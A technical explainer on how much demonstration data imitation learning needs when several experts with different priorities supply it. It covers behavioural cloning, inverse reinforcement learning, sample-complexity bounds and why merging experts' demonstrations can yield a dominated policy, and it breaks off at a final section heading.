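# How Much Data Is Needed to Learn from Several Experts Who Behave Differently

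## Learning from demonstrations by one expert or several

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns how to act by observing an expert, which is a person or another program that already acts well. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, allow for any number of such agents in their definition of the field but call them collectively "the expert", and much of the theory likewise assumes that a single policy produced the data. But Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, point out that the data for training robots and fine-tuning language models typically come from many operators, each with their own, often unstated, priorities. These operators will sometimes act differently in the same situation. Whether the learner then needs more data than it would for one expert depends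 on why the experts differ and on what the learner has to produce.

### Two drivers on the same roads

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a driver, a state might consist of the car's position and speed, the nearby traffic and the colour of the lights, and the actions are braking, accelerating and steering. |X| is the number of states.

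A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, in each state. Following a policy π produces rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, and its return J(π) is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. If every reward is 1, the return is 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The quantity 1/(1−γ) is called the effective horizon, and it is roughly the number of future steps that matter.

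Suppose two people drive the same roads and care about both speed and safety. The fast driver gives speed a weight of 0.8 and safety 0.2, and the careful driver does the reverse. On a slip road, with a lorry approaching, each must choose whether to pull in ahead of it or wait and pull in behind. In this example, with invented numbers, going ahead is worth 1.0 for speed and 0.3 for safety over the rest of the trip, while waiting is worth 0.2 for speed and 1.0 for safety. The fast driver goes ahead, because that scores 0.86 and waiting scores 0.36. The careful driver waits, because for him going ahead scores 0.44 and waiting scores 0.84. At a red light both drivers stop, because a crash would ruin the journey for both speed and safety.

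Two experts are distinct if their policies give different actions in at least one state. The slip road is a diverging state because the two drivers act differently there, while the red light is a common state. K is the number of diverging states. Neither driver is simply better than the other, since both policies are Pareto-optimal, meaning no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another.

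The fast driver also spends more time in the overtaking lane, where the careful one may hardly ever be. A policy's occupancy is the discounted share of time it spends in each state, or in each state-action pair. The occupancy of a state is (1−γ) times the sum, over all steps t, of γᵗ multiplied by the probability of being in that state at step t. With γ = 0.9, a car that is on the slip road at step 0 and on the motorway ever after has an occupancy of 0.1 for the slip road and 0.9 for the motorway. The return equals the effective horizon times the average reward under the policy's occupancy. The expert's occupancy also determines which states appear in the demonstrations.

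### What the learner sees and what it produces

A transition records a state, the action the expert took, and the next state. Some theorems use only the state and the action. A trajectory is a sequence of transitions from one run by one expert. With L distinct experts, N_l is the number of transitions from expert l, and N is the total across all experts. Demonstrations are labelled if they come with a record of which expert produced them. In most of the theory, the learner never sees a reward.

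Behavioural cloning is ordinary supervised learning in which the learner fits a policy to pairs of states and actions, with the expert's action as the correct answer for each state. With a small number of states, this means filling in a table. For each state in the data, the learner copies the expert's action, or the frequencies of the actions if the expert varies. For any other state, it has to guess. The learner obtains a policy but no description of the goal that the policy serves. The expert does not have to perform well. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, require the learner to match an arbitrary expert and do not assume that the expert is optimal.

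Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy that earns a high return. Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998. According to *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021), his motivations included computational models of human and animal behaviour, where the reward is hard to write down by hand. Ng and Russell (2000) then formulated the problem mathematically in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Two of their three methods assume that the expert's whole policy is known, and the third uses a finite set of trajectories, which is the realistic case.

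A policy is enough to drive the car, but a reward can also be used in conditions the driver never demonstrated. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell, who call the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". On an icy road, the careful driver's cloned policy will brake too late, because he never demonstrated braking on ice. His reward still applies there, and a planner with a model of how cars behave on ice can work out a new policy from it. However, demonstrations leave the reward ambiguous, because many rewards fit the same behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere.

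### Why experts behave differently

Suppose the record shows one driver pulling in ahead of the lorry at the slip road and the other waiting. This difference has at least four possible explanations, and one example is not enough to tell them apart.

The drivers may have different rewards, as in the story so far. Then the fast driver's behaviour at the slip road gives no information about what the careful driver would do there, so a learner that has to reproduce both needs demonstrations from both. Several of the IRL methods covered in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) make this assumption and group demonstrations by the reward behind them. Researchers have used one such method to sort students into types by their behaviour. The reward may also change within one trip. In the *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026), each demonstrated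 step follows one of K reward functions (a different K from the number of diverging states), so one person can act as several experts.

Experts may instead have the same reward but different environments. A driver towing a loaded trailer waits because the car cannot accelerate in time, but would go if the car were empty. Copying the trailer driver's actions in an empty car would be a mistake, yet the behavior in both cars is evidence about the same reward. A learner can therefore pool all the data to infer the reward, but only some of it to learn a policy for either car.

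Experts may also behave differently because they differ in skill, and the driver who pulled in may have misjudged the gap. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) shows how a less skilled demonstrator can increase the number of demonstrations needed in a one-step problem. The learner sees questions with one demonstrated answer each, has a finite list of candidate rewards, and must give one answer of its own. Let Δ be how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible average reward, and ε how far the learner may fall short of the demonstrator. The number of demonstrations grows like 1/ε + Δ/ε², multiplied by a factor that depends on the length of the list and the confidence required. With ε = 0.01, 1/ε + Δ/ε² is 100 for a perfect demonstrator, 1,100 for Δ = 0.1 and 5,100 for Δ = 0.5.

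An example with two possible answers, only one of them right, shows why the jump occurs. If a demonstrator picks the right answer 52% of the time, the learner has to work out which answer has the slight majority, and telling a 52–48 split from a 48–52 split takes thousands of samples. The demonstrator in this model is a distribution over answers for each question, so it could equally be a pool of people of mixed ability.

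The last explanation is that both actions were equally good and each driver happened to pick one. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies this case, again in one step. A mathematics problem, for example, can have millions of correct solutions that differ in approach or only in wording. The number of demonstrations their learner needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards and does not depend on how many correct answers exist. Learning from a thousand experts with different styles therefore need not take more data than learning from one, if all of them are right and any right answer will do. But Joshi and colleagues also construct cases in which maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting a clone, fails at every sample size even though every demonstration is correct.

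### One good policy, every expert's policy, or the reward

Whether any right answer will do depends on the learner's goal. In a road network with twenty junctions, where the left and right turns are equally good at each, there are 2²⁰, or just over a million, deterministic policies, all with the same return. A learner can find one good policy from one acceptable turn per junction, taken by any driver, but to reproduce how each person drives, it needs to see that person at all twenty junctions.

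The same distinction applies to the fast and the careful driver. Suppose they disagree in 50 of 1,000 states. If the goal is one Pareto-optimal policy and the demonstrations are labelled, the learner can discard the fast driver's demonstrations and clone the careful driver, so the second expert does not increase the amount of data needed. If the goal is a policy for every expert, the learner has to know what each driver does in each of the 50 states, and it can learn this only from that driver's data. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues need this distinction for their lower bound, which covers only learners whose l-th policy must correspond to the l-th expert. They remark that without this condition, a learner could output the same Pareto-optimal policy L times, and no bound involving N_l could hold.

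Recovering the reward, or each expert's reward, is a separate goal. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) use IRL to find a policy and prove that it performs nearly as well as the expert, even though the method may never recover the expert's reward. Success at imitation is therefore weak evidence that a learner has the right reward. If the two drivers share a reward but drive different cars, the second driver's demonstrations provide more evidence about that reward, but if their rewards differ, the learner has a second reward to infer.

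The claim that learning from several experts is harder than learning from one therefore has no definite meaning until we specify a goal and a baseline. For example, two experts who supply 5,000 transitions each could be compared with one expert who supplies 10,000, or with one who supplies 5,000. Pooling the two experts' data can look worse than the first baseline but better than the second.

### What the bounds count and what they claim

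The return gap ε is how much less return the learned policy earns than the expert it is compared with. Sample complexity is the number of expert transitions or trajectories a learner needs to reduce the gap to a given ε, either on average or with probability 1−δ.

Sample sizes given in trajectories can't be compared directly with those given in state-action pairs. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, count trajectories, each of a fixed length H. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues count state-action pairs and assume that each is an independent draw from the expert's occupancy distribution. A trajectory of 100 steps contains 100 pairs, but they are far from independent. For example, a learner gains little more from 100 consecutive moments on an empty motorway than from one of them. Foster and colleagues note that, for this reason, the standard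 error bound for behavioural cloning does not improve as trajectories get longer, even when the learner is choosing between only two policies.

A learner can get an independent state-action pair by letting the expert drive from a fresh start, stopping after each step with probability 1−γ, and keeping only the last state and action. This takes 1/(1−γ) steps on average, so if a theorem requires 1,000 independent pairs and γ = 0.99, collecting them this way takes about 100,000 steps of driving. Keeping the intermediate steps as well may help, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't account for them.

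An upper bound on sample complexity gives a number of samples with which a particular method reaches the stated gap on every problem in the class. A lower bound gives a number such that, for any method, some problem in the class requires at least that many samples, though easier problems may need far fewer. When the two bounds have the same order, as they do for a single expert in the basic setting, no other method can reduce the worst-case number of samples by more than a constant factor.

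Some published lower bounds are weaker than this because they concern only one method or one way of analysing it. Rajaraman and colleagues discuss an older example that researchers had used to show that a cloned policy's errors can compound, so that a learner with a given error rate loses a great deal of return. But behavioural cloning matches the expert exactly on this example after a single trajectory, so the example does not establish a lower bound on the amount of data needed.

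Most of these results also leave out constant factors, so bounds of the same order are compatible with true data requirements that differ by a factor of ten. These bounds can show that the requirement grows in proportion to the number of experts, but not that a second driver requires exactly twice as much data as the first.

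## How many transitions one expert requires, and why unrelated experts multiply the number

The simplest case has one deterministic expert, who always takes the same action in the same state, and a learner that clones the expert by recording its action for each observed state in a table. The learner has N state-action pairs, each drawn independently from the expert's occupancy. Every reward lies between 0 and 1, so no policy's discounted return can exceed the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ).

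### The learner errs only in states it has not seen

The expert always takes the same action in a given state, so one visit to a state is enough to learn the right action there. The learner can only go wrong in states missing from the data, so its error depends on how much time the expert spends in those states.

A state with occupancy p is missing from all N draws with probability (1−p)ᴺ, so it adds p(1−p)ᴺ to the expected occupancy of the unseen states. When N = 1,000, a state with p = 0.01 adds less than 0.000001, because the data almost certainly contain it. A state with p = 0.00001 is probably missing from the data, but it adds only about 0.00001 because the expert rarely visits it. A state with p = 0.001 adds about 0.00037, far more than either. The contribution is largest at p = 1/(N+1), where it is just under 1/(eN), so all |X| states together add at most |X|/(eN).

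The next step is to put a price on an error. Until it reaches its first unseen state, the learner does exactly what the expert would do and earns the same rewards. In the unseen state it has to guess. At worst, a wrong guess ends the journey and the learner collects nothing more, while the expert would have gone on collecting up to 1 per step. An error at step t therefore costs at most γᵗ/(1−γ), which is one effective horizon discounted back to the start. The expert's discounted number of steps in unseen states is their total occupancy times 1/(1−γ). Multiplying the two gives

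average return gap ≤ |X| / (e(1−γ)²N),

so N ≥ |X|/(e(1−γ)²ε) transitions are enough for an average gap of ε. One factor of 1/(1−γ) counts the opportunities for error and the other is the cost of each. Rajaraman and colleagues prove the unseen-state step for trajectories with the slightly larger constant 4/9 in place of 1/e, and Sheebaelhamd and colleagues use 1/e in the discounted setting.

For a road network with |X| = 1,000 states and γ = 0.9, the maximum return is 10. A gap of ε = 0.5 is 5% of that and allows the learner to have missed states where the expert spends 0.5% of its time. The formula gives N ≈ 73,600 transitions. Collecting them independently takes about ten steps of driving each, or about 736,000 steps in total. Halving ε doubles the number of transitions. Raising γ to 0.99 raises the maximum return to 100, and keeping the gap at 5% of that maximum then requires ten times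 as many transitions.

The 73,600 transitions come to about 74 per state, although one per state would be enough if the learner could choose them. Part of the excess is needed because the same states are drawn repeatedly. If the expert spent equal time in all 1,000 states, about 5,300 transitions would bring the unseen share down to 0.5%. The rest is needed because the guarantee must hold for every possible distribution of the expert's time, including one where he spends nearly all of it on one stretch of motorway and the other 999 states are rare. A designer who knows that traffic is spread evenly can plan for far fewer transitions.

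The formula also bounds only the average over many datasets, and a learner usually has one. Rajaraman and colleagues use a known result that, with probability 1−δ, the unseen share exceeds its average by less than 3√|X|·log(1/δ)/N. In the running example, requiring 95% confidence raises the requirement from 73,600 to about 130,000.

### No method can do much better

Rajaraman and colleagues show that no learner can improve on this use of the data by more than a constant factor, by constructing a family of problems in which the right actions are hidden in rare states.

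In driving terms, the states are one common road, many rare junctions and a ditch. At each step, the environment puts the car on the road or at a junction. Each junction comes up with probability 1/(N+1), the frequency at which a state contributes most to the unseen share. On the road and at every junction, one action is correct, and it was chosen at random beforehand. The expert always takes it, earns a reward of 1 and moves to a new random state. Any other action puts the car in the ditch, where it stays without reward until the end.

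Each rare junction is missing from the data with probability at least 1/e. The correct action at each junction was chosen at random, independently of the others, so at a missing junction the learner has no information about it and, whatever its method, guesses wrong at least half the time. Its chance of an error at each step is therefore of order |X|/N, and every error forfeits the rest of the journey.

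In the discounted version of this problem with 1,000 states, ten actions, γ = 0.9 and 73,600 transitions, about 367 junctions do not appear in the data and the learner loses about 0.43 on average. This lower bound is close to the upper bound of 0.5. However, the frequency of the rare junctions depends on N, so the hard problem is different for each amount of data. The lower bound does not imply that any one road network stays this hard as the data grow.

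Rajaraman and colleagues state the result in different notation. Their bound on the gap is of order |S|H²/N, where |S| is the number of states, N is the number of trajectories, and H, the length of each trajectory, corresponds to 1/(1−γ). Their expert may also act differently in the same state at different steps, so the learner has to fill in a separate table for each step, with |S|H entries in all. Writing |X| for the |S|H entries and n for the NH transitions in the N trajectories turns the bound into |X|H²/n, which is the discounted formula without its constant. A problem with 100 states and ten steps has 1,000 entries, like the running example.

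Being able to query the expert does not help in this family of problems. A learner that drives by itself and asks the expert what to do at each point learns nothing more once it is in the ditch, so it can do no better than follow the expert, which gives it the same kind of data as before. Querying can help in other problems. Foster and colleagues describe one with a state that the expert never visits but where his answer would reveal his whole policy. A learner that deliberately goes there needs only a handful of episodes. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) also looks for problems where interaction beats cloning, and its lower bound for cloning again relies on rare states. With too few trajectories, the probability is at least one half that the expert has demonstrated the action in at most a tenth of those states.

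Knowing the consequences of each action helps more generally, because a learner with a model of the roads can plan its way back after a mistake. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021) show in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* that such a learner can reduce the factor H² to H^1.5, but no further when there are three or more states. They believe the analysis carries over to discounted problems. If it does, the factor of 100 in the running example falls to about 32. They also show that knowing the expert is optimal can help, but only if the learner also has the model. Without a model, the |S|H²/N bound still holds even for an optimal expert.

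### When the states are too many to count

A table doesn't help a learner whose states are camera images, because the learner will hardly ever see the same image twice. Such a learner instead picks a policy from a restricted class Π, such as the policies that a given neural network can represent. The number of transitions required then grows with the logarithm of the size of Π instead of with the number of states.

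Suppose a candidate policy would depart from the expert at some point in at least a fraction p of the expert's trajectories. The chance that it agrees with the expert throughout n recorded trajectories is at most (1−p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). If there are |Π| candidate policies, the chance that any such policy fits all the data is at most |Π|e^(−pn). This bound equals δ when p = log(|Π|/δ)/n, with natural logarithms. So with probability at least 1−δ, every policy that fits all the data departs from the expert in at most this fraction of trajectories, and it loses at most R on each of them, where R is the largest total reward in a trajectory.

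Foster and colleagues prove a bound of this form, 8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/n, for cloning with the logarithmic loss, the standard training objective for language models. With R = 10, ε = 0.5 and 95% confidence, about 2,800 trajectories are enough for a million candidate policies, and about 5,000 are enough for a trillion. In the special case of a table, there are |A|^|X| ways to assign one of |A| actions to each of |X| states. The logarithm of that number is |X|·log|A|, so the number of trajectories again grows in proportion to |X|.

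The bound assumes that the class contains the expert's policy. If it doesn't, some error remains however much data is collected. How far the bound can be improved depends on the class. Foster and colleagues show that even with two candidate policies in a two-state problem, the average gap can't fall faster than H/n, so the bound must depend on the horizon. The logarithm of the class size is unavoidable for policies stored as tables, but some large classes need little data. If each of a million policies opens with a different action, one trajectory is enough to identify the expert.

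Foster and colleagues also tested how episode length affects a clone's loss, scaling the rewards so that the expert's total stayed the same at every length. The loss did not grow with length for a simulated walking figure or for the Atari game BeamRider. It did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences also require a more complex expert. This fits the theory, in which longer episodes raise a clone's loss either through larger total rewards or a larger class of policies.

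### Why a stochastic expert costs 1/ε² and not 1/ε

All of this assumes that one observation is enough to show what the expert does in a state. Suppose a driver at a fork takes the left road half the time. The learner must then estimate a frequency, and after n observations its estimate is typically off by 0.5/√n, which is 0.05 after 100 observations and 0.005 after 10,000. If the left road gives a return of 1 and the right road gives 0, a clone that turns left too rarely loses return equal to its error in the frequency. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes a hundred times the data, compared with ten times for a deterministic expert.

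Foster and colleagues trace both rates to the squared Hellinger distance between the clone's behaviour and the expert's. Cloning brings this distance below 2·log(|Π|/δ)/n whether or not the expert is stochastic, but how sensitive the distance is to a small error depends on the expert. When the clone gives an action a probability that is too high by q = 0.01, the distance is about q, or 0.01, if the expert never takes that action. If the expert takes it half the time, the distance is only about q², or 0.0001, and the learner needs a hundred times as much data to notice the error. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves that cloning converges at a rate of 1/N in the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is also quadratic in small errors of this kind. A rate of 1/N in such a measure becomes 1/√N in the return.

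The slow rate applies only to the extent that the expert's random choices affect the return. Foster and colleagues define a variance σ² that adds up, over a trajectory, the squared differences between the value of the action the expert took and the average value of his choices in that state. The gap is of order σ/√n, apart from logarithms and a term like the one for a deterministic expert. They also prove that no method can avoid the σ/√n, even with three states and two candidate policies. A driver who alternates between two equally good roads has σ = 0, so the fast rate applies. But σ can be as large as R. In that case, with R = 10 and ε = 0.5, σ²/ε² is 400 and R/ε is 20, so apart from constants, learning from the stochastic expert takes twenty times as much data as learning from a deterministic one. At ε = 0.05 it takes two hundred times as much.

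Rajaraman and colleagues prove that copying the observed frequencies gives an average gap of order |S|H²·log(N)/N for a stochastic expert too. This is compatible with the slower rate above because their result averages over datasets. At the fork, the learner's estimate is too high as often as it is too low, so its gains and losses cancel and only the unseen states contribute to the average. Any single dataset still has an error of about 0.5/√n, and Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound for single datasets, in which the loss is of order σ/√n with a probability of at least 1/8. Foster and colleagues add that the fast average rate is probably specific to small tables. People rarely act the same way every time, so for human demonstrators 1/ε² is the safer assumption, and 73,600 is an optimistic figure.

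Restricting the environment does not necessarily restore the fast rate. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) reports a lower bound by Moulin and colleagues for discounted problems with a linear structure, which also grows as 1/((1−γ)²ε²).

### Twenty unrelated experts

Suppose there are L deterministic experts and a learner must reproduce each of them to within ε. The experts are unrelated if one expert's action in a state gives no information about another's action there, as when each expert's action in every state is chosen independently at random and then fixed.

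The other drivers' actions then don't help the learner imitate the first driver. The learner could have generated equally useful records at random, and the lower bound for one expert already covers learners that do so. The first driver's data must therefore satisfy the bound on their own, and so must each other driver's. The total is of order L|X|/((1−γ)²ε). In the running example, one expert requires about 73,600 transitions, so 20 unrelated experts require about 1.47 million.

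The factor L would remain even if the other drivers' trips taught the learner how the roads work. Rajaraman and colleagues show that a learner that knows the consequences of every action still has an average gap of at least order |S|H/N. In their example, the car stays wherever it starts, and only the expert's action there earns a reward. Since actions don't move the car, any number of experts with different rewards can share this environment. The learner still needs data from each expert in proportion to the number of states, although with one factor of the horizon instead of two. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove the version with both factors of the horizon for two experts in one environment whose transitions the learner does not know. In the worst case, the data needed from each expert grows with the number of states where the two act differently, however much data the other supplies.

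The factor of 20 remains even if every driver spends equal time in all 1,000 states. Each driver then needs about 5,300 transitions, and all 20 together need about 106,000. The same multiplication applies to a restricted class of policies, Π. Choosing one policy for each of L experts means choosing from |Π|ᴸ combinations, whose logarithm is L·log|Π|. With a million candidate policies, 20 experts and 95% confidence that all 20 clones are good, the bound of Foster and colleagues is about 3,300 trajectories per expert, or 66,000 in total. Both figures are smaller for classes that are easier to learn than their size suggests.

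A large total number of transitions does not guarantee a small gap for an expert who supplied too few of them. If 20 drivers supply equal shares of 73,600 transitions, the learner has 3,680 from each, and the worst-case bound on each gap rises to 10, the entire return. With evenly spread traffic the bound is about 2.5, still five times the target. If 19 drivers supply 100,000 transitions each and the last supplies 1,000, the learner has more than 1.9 million in total but no useful worst-case guarantee for the last driver.

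The requirement is lower if only the average gap over all trips has to be small and most trips are for one person. If 81% of future trips are for one person and 1% are for each of 19 others, the total is smallest when the amount of data for each person is proportional to the square root of their share. The total then falls from 1.47 million transitions to about 577,000. But the bound on the gap is 0.2 for the first person and 1.8 for each of the others, so most of the reduction comes from accepting larger gaps for the other 19.

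Real drivers behave alike in some ways, such as stopping at red lights, and a learner that uses this agreement can need much less than L times the data. The factor L applies when the experts have no agreement the learner can use, or when the learner ignores it and trains a separate clone for each expert.

### A learner that wants only one good policy

As with the fast and the careful driver, the number of experts doesn't multiply the data required when the learner needs only one good policy and the demonstrations are labelled. The learner can clone the expert it has the most data on, and 73,600 transitions from him are enough even if there are 19 other drivers.

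How much this saves in practice depends on whether a company can choose whom to record. If it can, it needs only 73,600 transitions from one driver. If it inherits a fleet's records, split evenly among 20 drivers, it won't have 73,600 from any one of them until the records reach 1.47 million. Cloning one driver from that driver's data alone then requires as large a dataset as cloning all 20.

The exception also requires every expert to be acceptable, which holds if all of them are Pareto-optimal. If some drive badly, the expert with the most data may be one of them, and a learner without access to rewards cannot detect this.

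## Why merging all demonstrations can fail however much data there is

Cloning one driver leaves the other 19 drivers' records unused. A learner can use them all by merging the records into one dataset and training a single policy on it, which Sheebaelhamd and colleagues describe as common practice in robotics and in pretraining language models. This works if the experts act alike. If they have different priorities, another policy may beat the merged one on every objective, and the gap can stay the same however many records the learner collects.

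### What a clone of the merged data learns

Behavioural cloning picks the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. Suppose the merged data contain 400 records of the slip road. In 300 of them the fast driver pulls in ahead of the lorry, and in the other 100 the careful driver waits. If the clone pulls in ahead with probability p, the log-likelihood of these records is 300·log p + 100·log(1−p). This is highest at p = 0.75, so the clone pulls in ahead three times out of four.

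In general, expert l supplies about N_l·ν_l(x) records of state x, where ν_l(x) is his occupancy of that state. With enough data, the clone takes action a in state x with probability

π(a|x) = Σ_l N_l ν_l(x) π_l(a|x) / Σ_l N_l ν_l(x).

This is the average of the experts' choices, weighted by each expert's number of visits. The fast driver influences the clone's behavior in the overtaking lane more because he spends more time there. At a red light the weights make no difference, because both drivers stop.

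### One state and three actions

Sheebaelhamd and colleagues use an example to prove that merging can fail. The example has two objectives, three actions and a single state, to which every action leads back. The first action gives a reward of 1 on the first objective and 0 on the second, and the second action does the reverse. The third gives 5/6 on both. One expert always takes the first action and the other always takes the second. Both experts' policies are Pareto-optimal, since any other policy would get less reward on the expert's preferred objective.

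If each expert supplies half the data, the clone takes each of the first two actions half the time and never takes the third. With γ = 0.9, the returns are as follows.

| Policy | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|
| First expert | 10 | 0 |
| Second expert | 0 | 10 |
| Clone of the merged data | 5 | 5 |
| Always the third action | 8.33 | 8.33 |

The clone earns half the maximum on both objectives, while the third action earns five sixths. The gap is 1/3 per step, or 1/(3(1−γ)) in total, which is 3.33 for the γ = 0.9 used here and 33.3 for γ = 0.99.

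More data can't reduce this gap. The clone splits its choices evenly after one record from each expert, and it still does after a billion from each. It copies the merged data perfectly, so the gap comes from merging the data. The errors in the previous section, including the slowly shrinking one for stochastic experts, come instead from having too few records.

The learner can't detect the problem from the data either, because neither expert takes the third action. If that action earned a reward of only 0.4 on each objective, the data would be identical, but the merged policy would be Pareto-optimal.

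The failure also occurs when the experts contribute unequal amounts of data. If 90% of the data come from the first expert, the clone earns 0.9 and 0.1 per step, but a policy that takes the first action 40% of the time and the third action 60% of the time earns 0.9 and 0.5. A similar improvement is possible whenever both experts contribute data.

The example needs experts with lopsided priorities. An expert who gives the first objective a weight of w and the second 1−w prefers the first action to the third only if w is above 5/6. The fast driver, whose weight on speed is 0.8, would therefore take the third action, and so would the careful driver. Experts with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 ignore the third action only if its reward is at most 0.8 on each objective, which limits the gap to 0.3 per step.

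### Averaging in each state or choosing one expert for each run

A learner could also combine two experts by tossing a coin at the start of each run and following one of them to the end. A policy cloned from the merged data instead makes a new random choice in every state where the experts disagree, so it can switch between them partway through a run.

Suppose a narrow lane has an exit at each end and three positions in between. One driver always leaves by the west exit and the other by the east exit, and each run starts at one of the three positions at random. Each driver needs one, two or three moves to leave, with an average of two. All of the first driver's runs pass through the westernmost position, but the second driver visits it only when he starts there. The merged clone therefore goes west with probability 3/4 at that position, 1/2 in the middle and 1/4 at the easternmost position.

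This clone sometimes turns round, which neither driver does. But it also heads for the nearer exit more often than they do, and its average is again exactly two moves. If it ignored the number of visits and tossed a fair coin at every position, the average would rise to 3.33.

The equality in the first case follows from the linear equations that define occupancy. A state's occupancy is its share of the starting probability plus the discounted flow from other states. Because these equations are linear, the weighted average of two experts' occupancies also satisfies them, and the policy with that occupancy is the merged clone. With unlimited independent draws from the experts' occupancies, the clone's expected return is the average of the experts' returns, weighted by their shares of the data. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues warn that averaging state by state can give a return well below this,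 but their explanation uses the average that ignores how often each expert visits a state. A tabular clone with ample data avoids the extra loss, but a clone with little data, or a neural network that blurs neighbouring states together, may not.

Choosing one expert at random for each run doesn't solve the problem in the three-action example, because the expected return is the same. Half the runs earn 10 and 0 and the other half earn 0 and 10, so the average is 5 on each objective, well short of the third action's 8.33 on both. Each run could have come from a Pareto-optimal expert, so the random choice may be acceptable if the runs serve different people and each is content with either driver. The third action is better for one person who takes many trips and cares about both objectives.

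Merging the demonstrations is harmless if some single weighting of the objectives makes both experts optimal. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues show that any policy that picks one or the other expert's action in each state is then optimal for that weighting too. Experts with opposite priorities usually don't meet this condition. In three small simulated worlds, each with two experts who cared about only one objective apiece, the merged clone did not reach the set of Pareto-optimal returns as the dataset grew, while clones of the separate experts did, averaged over 100 trials.

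In one of these worlds, Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine can collect a small treasure nearby or spend more time reaching a larger one. The merged clone chose at random in every state where the experts disagreed. The nearest Pareto-optimal policy chose at random in only one state, where it decided between two adjacent treasures.

Another example is a Y-shaped maze, with gold at the end of one branch and a gem at the end of the other. Every move in the stem, including the move out of the fork, carries a 10% risk of ending the run. Mixing the experts lowers the return even without the dithering at the fork that Sheebaelhamd and colleagues blame for the failure. Runs start anywhere in the maze, so an expert who wants gold but starts in the gem branch has to cross the dangerous fork. A policy that always leaves by the branch it starts in, and picks a branch at random when it starts in the stem,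 collects about 4% more of both prizes than an even mixture of the experts.

### Models that can represent several actions

With continuous actions, such as steering angles, a clone may average the experts' actions. If one driver swerves 30 degrees left around an obstacle and another swerves 30 degrees right, the single prediction with the smallest squared error is straight ahead, into the obstacle. This is worse than copying one driver some of the time and the other the rest, because neither driver took the predicted action.

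Generative policies avoid this by learning a distribution over actions that can have several separate peaks, called modes. Diffusion and flow models, for example, turn random noise into an action, so some noise values produce a left swerve and others a right swerve. A model that draws new noise at every step can still go left and then right. Many current models therefore choose a short sequence of actions at a time, so each choice lasts longer. A model that kept its choice for a whole run would be following one randomly chosen expert. In the three-action example, even a perfect model of this kind would take each of the first two actions half the time, because it is trained to reproduce the merged data.

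Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, tested both kinds of model on four simulated navigation tasks with 2, 4, 16 and 16 valid routes. The policy saw one image and had to plan all 60 steps in advance. A model that predicted a single action sequence failed every time on all four tasks. The generative models found nearly all the routes, but on the two tasks with 16 routes they succeeded in only 37% to 52% of attempts. The researchers attribute this to the smoothness of the function that turns noise into actions. Noise values between those for two valid routes produce an intermediate route, which may run into an obstacle, and a smoother function has a wider range of these intermediate values.

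They also trained a surgical robot on demonstrations of two different ways to grasp tissue. The averaging model never succeeded. Another model, which had collapsed onto one of the two ways during training, succeeded 85% of the time. The robot needed only one valid way to complete the task, so losing the other did little harm.

A high score on standard robot benchmarks is weak evidence that a model trained on merged demonstrations can handle experts who disagree, because the demonstrations in these benchmarks hardly conflict. Datres and colleagues estimated that five of them average between 1.0 and 1.2 modes per state, compared with about 2.3 for the tissue task when looking 30 steps ahead. Models that predict a single action remained competitive on these benchmarks. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared policies across 28 benchmarks in *Much Ado About Noising* and likewise attributed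 the advantage of generative policies mainly to adding noise during training and computing the action in several steps.

Real conflicts remain difficult for generative models. In the autonomous driving paper *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a basic *Diffusion-2BC* model used for comparison could represent both left and right turns, but it sometimes drove inconsistently through a city when it wasn't given a route.

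The mix of demonstrations matters too. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) describes a picking task with three behaviours and 21 demonstrations of each. Policies trained on unbalanced versions of the dataset were significantly less successful at whichever behaviour was under-represented. One would expect this from a clone that weights each behaviour by its share of the demonstrations.

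Differences in speed alone can also cause problems for a clone, even when the experts agree about the task. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied a robot model that predicts action sequences of a fixed length. If two operators move the robot's hand along the same path at different speeds, the training data contains two different sequences for the same situation. The researchers trained a second model to predict the typical speed in each situation and rescaled the demonstrations to match, but kept the differences in path.

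This raised the average score on four tasks, including folding shorts and pouring water, from 0.46 to 0.53 out of 1. In a separate test of wiping a table and making a sandwich, 60 rescaled demonstrations worked better than 120 unscaled ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of operators, since one person's speed also varies. Shi and colleagues point out that the method wouldn't suit a task like table tennis, where speed is part of the skill. Still, the results suggest that some apparent disagreements between experts can safely be averaged.

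### Teachers who want nearly the same thing

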